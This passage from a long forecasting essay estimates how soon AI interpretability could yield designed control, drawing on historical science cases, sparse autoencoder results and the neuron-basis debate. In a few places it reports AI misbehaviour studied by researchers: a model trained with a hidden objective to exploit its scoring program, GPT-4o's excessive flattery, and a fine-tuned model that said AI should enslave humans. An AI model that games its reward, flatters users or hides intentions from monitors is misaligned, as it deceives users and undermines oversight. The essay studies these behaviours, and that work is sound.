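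The waits in the physics cases also get longer if the start or end point changes. Segrè (1989), in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, recalls that Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, almost five years before anyone realised that the neutrons were splitting uranium nuclei. Counting from those experiments doubles the wait for a reactor to eight years. The wait from the discovery of fission would be 16 years if it ended with the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid, in 1954, instead of the Chicago pile, which produced about half a watt.

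The transistor's wait ranges from 9 to about 26 years, depending on which events mark its start and end. A strict reader might start in 1938, when three physicists independently gave the first satisfactory explanation of why current flows only one way through some semiconductor contacts, and count nine years to 1947. A reader who cares about practical use might stop later. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on December 29th*, transistors took about ten years after 1947 to replace vacuum tubes in computer design, because manufacturers had to learn to make them reliable. Counting from 1931 to that point gives about 26 years.

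The estimate for flight depends on which events mark the start and end. Frederick Lanchester published the basis of Prandtl's theory in 1907, four years after the Wrights first flew, but counting from Euler's equations to Prandtl's theory gives more than 160 years.

### An estimate with a constant rate

To turn the waits into a forecast, the simplest assumption is that a problem whose cause is known has the same chance of being solved in every year that it remains open. The yearly rate, r, is then the number of successes divided by all the years of waiting, including those of unfinished cases. The chance of success within t years, and the median wait, by which half of such problems would be solved, are

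P = 1 − e^(−rt)

median = ln 2/r ≈ 0.693/r

In six cases, researchers had located a cause or mechanism and then tried to design something from it. Five succeeded, after 4 years (fission), 16 (the transistor), 23 (cystic fibrosis), 41 (chronic myeloid leukaemia) and 66 (sickle cell disease). Work on Huntington's disease has not yet succeeded after 33 years. The waits add up to 183 years, so the rate of success, r, is 5/183, or about 2.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the median wait is 25 years and the chance of success within ten years is 24 per cent.

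Huntington's disease adds to the years but not to the successes. Leaving it out would cut the median to 21 years.

Other defensible choices of cases and dates give other answers:

| Cases | Successes | Years of waiting | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six cases | 5 | 183 | 25 years | 24% |
| The four diseases only | 3 | 163 | 38 years | 17% |
| The six, with leukaemia dated from 1985 | 5 | 158 | 22 years | 27% |
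| The six plus the worm | 5 | 223 | 31 years | 20% |
| The six plus the worm, without fission | 4 | 219 | 38 years | 17% |
| The six plus the other five waits for a use | 10 | 337 | 23 years | 26% |
| The six, if the FDA approves AMT-130 in 2027 | 6 | 184 | 21 years | 28% |

The leukaemia row starts from the fused protein instead of the abnormal chromosome, because the protein is closer to what researchers had for cystic fibrosis in 1989. The worm fits less well, because researchers started with a wiring diagram instead of a located cause and are waiting for a forecast of the animal's behaviour instead of a treatment. Its 40 years should still be included, since leaving out brain circuits because progress on them has been poor would bias the estimate towards shorter times.

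A single approval could lower the median from 25 years to 21. If the US regulator approves the gene therapy AMT-130 in 2027, Huntington's will count as a success at 34 years. But that might happen before anyone is sure that the treatment slows the disease. HDBuzz explains that the company has applied for accelerated approval, which allows a promising treatment onto the market early on condition that larger and longer studies keep showing that it works.

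### What is wrong with the estimate

With only six cases, the estimate is very uncertain. The cases include five successes in 183 years, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of successes over that time runs from 1.6 to 11.7. This corresponds to a median of between 11 and 78 years. The range accounts only for chance, and assumes that the cases were chosen fairly and dated correctly.

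The six cases are not a fair sample. They are in the table because people remember them, and people remember the transistor because it worked. Few people write the history of a disease gene that has led to no treatment. If, for illustration, we added 20 diseases that researchers still cannot treat 30 years after finding the genes, the total would rise to 783 years with the same five successes, the median would rise to about 109 years, and the chance of success within ten years would fall to 6 per cent. Nobody knows how many forgotten cases should be added, but the number is certainly above zero.

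A constant rate is also unrealistic for most of these problems. For a newly found disease gene, the formula gives a 13 per cent chance of an approved treatment within five years. The real chance is close to zero, because clinical trials and the regulator's review alone took a median of eight years in McNamee's sample. The rate might later rise as tools improve, or fall because the problems that stay open longest tend to be the hard ones. Six cases are too few to show which effect is larger.

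Another fault is that the list mixes whole fields with single problems. Huntington's disease is one disease, while "heredity" covers every inherited trait in every species. A field seems to finish quickly if one success is enough, and slowly if everything in it has to be solved. If ten separate problems are each solved at the 2.7 per cent yearly rate, the median wait is 2.5 years for the first solution and about 99 years for all ten. Two people could therefore agree on the rate but disagree about whether AI will be understood soon or in a century, if one is thinking of the first behaviour to be explained and the other of the last.

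### Which class does AI belong to?

Even with a long and unbiased list, we would still have to decide which cases resemble AI. The philosopher Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* explains that an event can be classified in many ways and that its probability can change with the classification. For example, a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with the smokers, the runners and the 50-year-olds, and each group has its own death rate.

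The six cases fall into classes with very different rates, so the estimate depends mostly on which class a forecaster chooses. The two physics devices, the reactor and the transistor, had two successes in 20 years, which gives a median wait of 7 years and a 63 per cent chance of success within ten. The four diseases give a median of 38 years and a 17 per cent chance. The worm alone has no successes, so its rate could be anywhere from zero to fairly small. A forecaster who thinks neural networks are engineered devices will prefer the first class, and one who thinks they are more like living things will prefer the diseases or the worm.

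Narrowing the class to a single field doesn't remove the problem. In aerodynamics, whether flight counts as a finished case depends on the speed. Ordinary wings were in use for 15 years before there was a usable theory of them. For supersonic flight, the theory came first. By the end of the 1920s, Jakob Ackeret had simplified it enough to calculate the lift and drag of a supersonic wing, and nobody flew at such speeds until 1947. Above about five times the speed of sound, engineers still couldn't predict the airflow reliably decades later. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, an American programme in the 1980s aimed to replace the Space Shuttle with an aircraft that would use air-breathing engines for much of the way to orbit. By the early 1990s it was clear that the programme had started too soon, because nobody knew exactly how air would behave during a key part of the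 flight. Physicists had written down the equations for such flows more than a century earlier, and computers had produced an answer, but no test facility could check it.

### Is a rough estimate better than none?

Dropping the arithmetic and judging AI on its own details would not avoid the reference class problem. Hájek argues that the problem also affects versions of the other main accounts of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A researcher who studies neural networks closely and feels that ten years is about right is still relying on some sense of how such efforts usually go. That sense also comes from a class of cases, but nobody else can see which cases are in it or ask why the failures are missing.

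Kahneman and Tversky's work gives a second reason, since people who plan from the details of a case alone tend to underestimate delays. Even a rough estimate can correct for that. In every row of the table of variants, the chance of success within ten years is between 17 and 28 per cent. Someone who thinks designed control of AI is nearly certain by the mid-2030s may be right, but ought to explain why AI is more like fission than cystic fibrosis. Someone who thinks it impossible in that time ought to explain why AI is unlike the reactor, which took four years, and levodopa, which took ten.

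A number that comes from a formula can look better founded than it is. The figure of 25 years is a useful starting point, but it should be revised, perhaps by a lot, to fit evidence about AI. It is too rough for the difference between 25 years and 22 to matter.

### The dates for AI at face value

For AI, the starting year could be 2014, when researchers were beginning to work out what units inside image-recognition networks respond to, or 2020, when some of the first detailed accounts of circuits in such a network appeared. Adding 25 years gives 2039 or 2045. If AI were typical of the six cases, and if researchers had located the relevant mechanism in the starting year, an AI problem would have an even chance of reaching designed control by that date.

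The spread around these dates is very wide. At a constant rate of 2.7 per cent a year, the middle half of waits falls between about 11 and 51 years. Counting from 2020, that means a 50 per cent chance of a date between 2031 and 2071, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes earlier and 25 per cent that it comes later.

Adding 25 years to a past start date gives too early a median if the problem is still unsolved, because the calculation includes the chance that it was solved in the meantime. By 2026 that chance was 28 per cent from a 2014 start and 15 per cent from a 2020 start. Under a constant rate, years without a solution do not make one more likely in the next year, just as a run of tails does not make heads more likely on the next toss. So if the problem is unsolved at the end of 2026, the median wait is another 25 years from then, whichever start date is used.

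| Median wait | Clock starts in 2014 | Clock starts in 2020 | Still unsolved at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years (the six cases) | 2039 | 2045 | 2052 |
| 31 years (with the worm) | 2045 | 2051 | 2058 |
| 38 years (with the worm, without fission) | 2052 | 2058 | 2065 |

The last column is the most consistent with the assumption, but the assumption also looks least plausible there, because the estimate leaves out everything researchers learned between 2014 and 2026. If progress accumulates, as it did between the fused leukaemia protein and imatinib, the true median should be earlier than 2052.

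It could also be much later, because all these dates assume that AI researchers already have a located cause, as Ingram did in 1957, or a working theory of the mechanism, as Wilson did in 1931. If they had only found patterns by 2014 or 2020, the waits for a theory are a closer match. Those seven rows of the first table contain five successes in 647 years, which gives a median wait of 90 years. Counting from 2020, the median date for a theory that predicts would be 2110, and the wait for a designed use would follow.

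## How far has the study of neural networks come?

Whether 25 years or 90 is the better starting estimate for AI depends on how much of the mechanism researchers already know. By late 2026 they could make statistical predictions of a large network's average error before training it. They could also make mechanistic predictions about some very small networks and a few isolated circuits in large ones. For whole language models, they were still mostly at the description stage. They could name many of a model's parts, but could rarely use them to predict how it would behave in a new situation.

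### Neurons, features and circuits

Interpretability researchers began with networks that process images, and some of their early findings about neurons helped predict how a network would behave. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network that had learned from captioned pictures. They found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that a written label might fool the network, though it didn't show how strong the effect would be. When they stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7 per cent confidence.

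Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents many more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. The activity of n neurons is a list of n numbers, which defines a direction in n-dimensional space. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√n, or 1 per cent if n is 10,000, so features would interfere little with one another as long as only a few were active at once.

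A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It approximates the network's activity, x, as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is. Training reduces the sum of the approximation error and a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …), which pushes most f values to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse approximation. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to describe them. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

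In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested the Dallas circuit by replacing the features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. When they used features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered Constantinople. These were correct mechanistic predictions about a single kind of question. The researchers also said their tracing method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

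The same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a contest to see whether auditors could find a flaw in a model without being told what it was. The researchers trained the model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because the program supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. Amodei notes that some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But all three could also search the training data, while the fourth team could only converse with the model, so the contest doesn't show how well the tools would work alone.

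### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found a serious problem with the standard tests of sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights, which had never learned anything. Both sets of autoencoders got similar scores for how well they reconstructed the network's activity and how well an AI system could describe their features. This can happen because a random network still receives real text, and some pattern in its activity will respond consistently to a particular word. A good score therefore shows that a description fits the activity, but not that the network uses the feature to compute anything.

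Replacing a network's activity with the autoencoder's approximation also makes the network perform much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this at one layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means replacing several layers at once, which may reduce performance further.

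Simpler methods have often done better than sparse autoencoders in practice. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoder features were worse at recognising harmful requests than a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a network's activity. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, cites a similar result. Sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, which tests methods for finding concepts in language models and using them to steer the output.

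### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That year Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata and colleagues have since carried out preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model. They treat each sign of a neuron's activity as a separate "pole", so a neuron that responds to one thing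 with positive values and another with negative values counts as two poles. They estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures measure different things. The OpenAI project had GPT-4 describe each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then use the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. For 1.7 per cent of neurons, the predictions captured roughly half the variation. The 90 per cent figure counts poles judged to have "one main job" based on what their activity has in common, and a pole could pass that test even if nobody could predict its activity well. Counting poles also makes a neuron with two opposite jobs look simpler.

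Cammarata says the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures depends on where researchers set their thresholds. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, but it also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Researchers who include the weak activity have to decide whether the neuron has one job or several. The result also depends on whether they define strong activity by percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's maximum. He puts the share nearer 97 per cent when he considers only strong activity in the smaller sets he has examined more closely. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even the few per cent not understood would be tens of thousands of neurons.

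Some neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things only because of limitations in the tools used to study them. One neuron responded to the Titanic and also seemed to respond to unrelated text. In many of those unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", which the tool didn't detect because it analyzed only the words before the neuron's response.

### The case against superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. Cammarata accepts that many neurons looked polysemantic but thinks researchers misread the reason.

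The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape common to both. The network also had a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if it were stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata found that no later neuron retrieves it. He says this was the only circuit of its kind that the original researchers had shown, and he knows of no other published example.

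Cammarata blames InceptionV1's unreadable last layer on its architecture. When he applied later design changes, meant to help deep networks learn, without altering the network's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should have contained more arbitrary mixtures. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, which larger versions divided into particular kinds. This is the strongest evidence in the essay because the two explanations predict different results, although it comes from one family of image networks and relies on people's judgement of what is readable.

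Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to more related things during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

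### Checks on the neuron claims

The following month, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activity to zero raised the model's error at predicting text by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents describe each neuron they tested. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

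That accuracy is less useful for rare events than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage in 1,000, and predictions based on the description are wrong for 5 per cent of the passages where it fires strongly and 5 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 passages, the predictions would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with activity simulated from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the real activity. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

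*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published anonymously by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the first of these tests on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and counted the neurons each model needed per token (a word or piece of a word). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Counting an expert that is always active, which Goodfire had left untouched, also raised the share kept in Goodfire's own model from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

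Support for neurons has also come from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the model's output instead of only what makes them fire. When a neuron has activity a, it adds

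a × w

to the running total that passes from layer to layer, where w is a list of numbers fixed by training. A neuron can therefore fire in unrelated passages for the same purpose. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Its automated description did not mention the name.

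Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact was spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many of them, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

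These results weaken the case for superposition in neurons but don't rule it out elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects language models to compress features into overlapping directions in the running total between layers. She doesn't expect the same in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need another method for the signals that pass between them.

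*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite result for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Combinations of neurons explained its activity more fully than single neurons did, and people found the combinations easier to understand. This shows that a network's neurons are not always readable, though it does not refute Cammarata's account, which attributes unreadable neurons to old architectures.

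### What the critics dispute

Several prominent researchers thought Cammarata's essay promised too much, according to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it mostly a hunch that did not make the hard problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay gave the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the outlook for interpretability much.

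Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Others can repeat the measurements in the November papers, which partly answers the charge that the essay was a hunch but does less to answer Hilton. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a network someone understands, so the figure of 0.01 per cent is better read as a strong opinion than a measurement. Both it and Cammarata's 90 per cent could be true, because someone can know what most neurons mainly do without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to choose one word. Jonas and Kording faced the same difficulty with a chip of only 3,510 transistors, each of which does something simple.

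### From named parts to predicted behaviour

For one small network, researchers have explained the whole calculation. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 3 gives 2. They found that it turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

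Here a and b are the numbers being added, and w is one of a few frequencies the network learned during training. The network gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. When the researchers removed the frequencies they had identified, the network failed, and when they removed the others it still worked, as their account of the mechanism predicted. But Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed later that year that a similar network can learn the same task by a different method, so an explanation of one network may not fit another.

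A language model has no single formula of this kind, and effects may not combine simply. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the common assumption that each direction in a model's activity stands for one concept, with distance along it giving the concept's strength. Researchers can steer a model by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activity. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Someone who had named this vector from its effect at one strength would have wrongly predicted its effect at another. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced their own task when used alone but an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt deliberately trained these vectors, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

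Descriptions of a network's parts also depend on the text researchers used to find them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) contrasts Goodfire's results with one of the field's original aims, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone has seen it. A neuron's description may be accurate for billions of words of ordinary text but reveal little about what the neuron does in unusual situations, where people most want predictions.

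So far, people have usually discovered new problems with a model by observing its behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people detected and fixed the problem without, as far as the public knows, finding any circuit responsible for it. Potts is optimistic about interpretability in the long run but wrote that it still had no success story in safety.

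The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice on other subjects and said that AI should enslave humans, although these training examples contained only code. Researchers have since found features linked to this change, but only after they knew what to look for.

### What scaling laws predict

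Researchers can predict some totals well without tracing any circuit. The main one is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 language models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling the data would lower it to 1.91, and doubling the weights would lower it to 1.92. Such formulas are called scaling laws. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to part of the data and got quite different constants, but their version gives 1.97 for the same model, so the two formulas nearly agree within the range of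 the data.

OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss. According to its technical report, the company made the prediction shortly after training began, using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was accurate. It was statistical, like predictions from the breeder's equation, because nobody had derived the constants from how a network learns. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for about 70 years before Newton explained them.

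Forecasting a particular ability is harder, even when the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from 11 to 60 per cent. A forecaster who doesn't know how many steps matter could easily miss such a jump. OpenAI used smaller models to predict GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems, but it also reported a task on which earlier models had got worse as they grew and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Loss also doesn't directly show whether a model will flatter or deceive its users.

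Theory has produced one clear case of controlling networks by design, though it concerns their training rather than their behaviour. The best size for each training step normally changes as a network gets wider, and finding it by trial and error on a huge network takes a lot of computation. Greg Yang and colleagues used a mathematical analysis of infinitely wide networks to work out how to rescale the weights and steps so that the best step size stays nearly the same. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published model of that size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much computation as the training.

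### The forecasts from inside the field

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The scan would reveal a wide range of problems in an advanced model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He also set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

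A confident bet on ten years or less assumes a probability well above the 17 to 28 per cent suggested by the historical cases. However, those cases mostly concern working treatments and devices, while Amodei's scan only has to diagnose. It could detect deception from activity that merely tends to accompany it, just as a brain implant can respond to a rhythm whose cause is disputed. That would be statistical prediction, which other sciences often reached much sooner.

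The evidence published by early December 2026 does not show that Anthropic's goal for 2027 is close. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered, but that neurons were usually worse at recognising harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output, but also describes a much larger volume of automatic processing beneath those concepts. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so researchers can calculate what share they detect only for flaws they planted themselves.

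In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for bad intentions that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of past misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of the leading teams are now putting less effort into full understanding, but Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The change therefore does not prove that full understanding is out of reach.

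The ten-year forecast by Simon and colleagues is about a different kind of understanding. They want a theory of training that would, for example, derive scaling laws from first principles and remove most of the trial and error in choosing training settings. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. Their theory would describe averages and totals, and they say it should not try to describe everything. If they are right, by 2036 researchers may be able to explain why larger models make fewer errors, but still not why a particular model lied to a particular user.

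## Do neural networks differ enough to break the comparison?

Anyone who expects reliable scans of AI models within ten years needs a reason to think that networks are easier to study than cells or brains, because the historical cases suggest a much longer wait. One good reason is that researchers can observe and alter every part of a network, usually in minutes. But fast experiments shorten the wait only if slow experiments were the cause, and in several earlier fields much of the delay came from not knowing what to look for.

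### What researchers can do with a network

Hodgkin and Huxley had to work out the equations for a nerve fibre from measurements, but neural network researchers start with the equations because people wrote them. Simon and colleagues think few fast-moving sciences have rules this visible or let researchers choose so freely what to measure. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this access to having a perfect map of someone's brain and a separate electrode on every neuron.

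Researchers can also change whatever they can read. They can alter a single neuron, or record a model's activity on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. They have used the second technique to find where a model stores certain facts.

Exact copies remove a problem that slows medicine. Patients differ from one another, so a trial needs enough of them for the differences to average out. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is

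n = 16/d²

where d is the treatment's effect divided by the typical variation between patients. If the effect is half as large as that variation, each group needs 64 people. A network researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a change, and if the random settings are fixed, any difference comes from the change. The effect may vary between prompts, but testing thousands of them can take less than a day.

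Researchers also don't have to run a clinical trial before disabling part of a network. But in McNamee's sample of drugs, trials and regulatory review took a median of only 8 years out of 36, so a field that skipped them would still have waited about 28.

Some network experiments are slow too. To find out how a large model acquired a behaviour, researchers may have to retrain it with something changed, which can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. They usually experiment on small models instead and hope the results carry over, much as geneticists did with flies.

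### Why full access has not been enough

Jonas and Kording had full access to a microprocessor, but could not explain how it worked using standard methods. Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe a similar problem with neural networks in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system calculates, the procedure it follows, and the hardware or software that carries out the procedure. With a trained network, researchers already know the hardware and software. They can list every multiplication, but still have to discover what the numbers represent and what procedure the multiplications implement.

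Networks also have backup parts, which Sejnowski had named as one way brains differ from chips. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have found separate clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and have seen some components take over when others were switched off. Disabling one component at a time would miss these backups. Testing combinations would be a lot of work even with fast experiments, because 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

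The training data are a further obstacle. Researchers can read any example a network learned from, but Simon and colleagues concede that the data as a whole have resisted simple description. The 70-billion-weight model mentioned earlier learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 8,000 years to read without a break. Simon and colleagues invite sceptics to write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats from a picture's pixels alone. People built neural networks because they could not write such formulas, so a full explanation of a network may have to be very detailed.

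They answer that a theory of training can leave out most of that detail and build on statistical regularities in the data, such as the rule that a language's second most common word appears roughly half as often as its most common one.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

If differently trained networks represented the world in the same way, an explanation of one would apply to the others, just as results from flies often applied to people.

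Simon and colleagues collect evidence that different neural networks can end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks improve, even when one learned from pictures and another from text.

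Part of that evidence came from a fault in the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same n items and record d numbers from each network for every item. If the numbers are pure noise, equally strong in every direction, a popular score called CKA comes out at roughly

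d/(n + d)

on a scale where 1 means identical. With 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.09 if d is 100, and 0.5 if d is 1,000. Deeper networks also gain an unfair advantage, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304.

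Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by measuring how much similarity would appear by chance. They shuffled the items, so that one network's response to "cat" might be paired with the other's response to "bridge", and measured the similarity that remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still had similar close neighbours for each item. For instance, two networks might both place "kitten" and "dog" nearest to "cat", but at different distances.

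*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights resembled one another mainly in how they represented their input, and much less in the later processing that produces an answer. Untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA and trained ones 0.612, so training seems to have made the models less alike. Both figures may include some of the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues described. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have also not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging towards.

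Tools for reading what a model has taken in may therefore transfer to new models better than explanations of how a model reaches a decision. That would be unfortunate for safety research, which is largely about decisions.

### Unfamiliar prompts and new models

People can also type anything into a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. testingthewaters would like explanations to be tested on nonsense, on attempts to get round a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. The post also suggests that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

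Mechanistic prediction can work even when the range of possible inputs is enormous. The genetic code, for example, has only 64 entries but covers every possible gene. Nobody knows whether language models have anything as compact.

Genetics also had the advantage that its subject stayed the same. The huntingtin gene works as it did in 1993, while AI companies replace their models within months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used six published explanations of circuits as a test, and four of them concerned versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

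Newer models can also be harder to study, because their written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. But changes can also make models easier to study, as later design improvements did for Cammarata's image networks. A company could also choose to keep using a model that researchers understood well, while doctors can't choose a human body that is easier to understand.

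### How much would faster experiments save?

A simple calculation shows how far quick experiments could shorten a historical delay. The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured how the earlier fields divided their time. Suppose a field took 30 years, and that researchers spent 70 per cent of that time waiting for experiments and 30 per cent finding the right concepts, such as the order of the letters in DNA. If p is the share spent on experiments and s is how many times faster they become, the new wait in years is

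T = 30 × (p/s + 1 − p)

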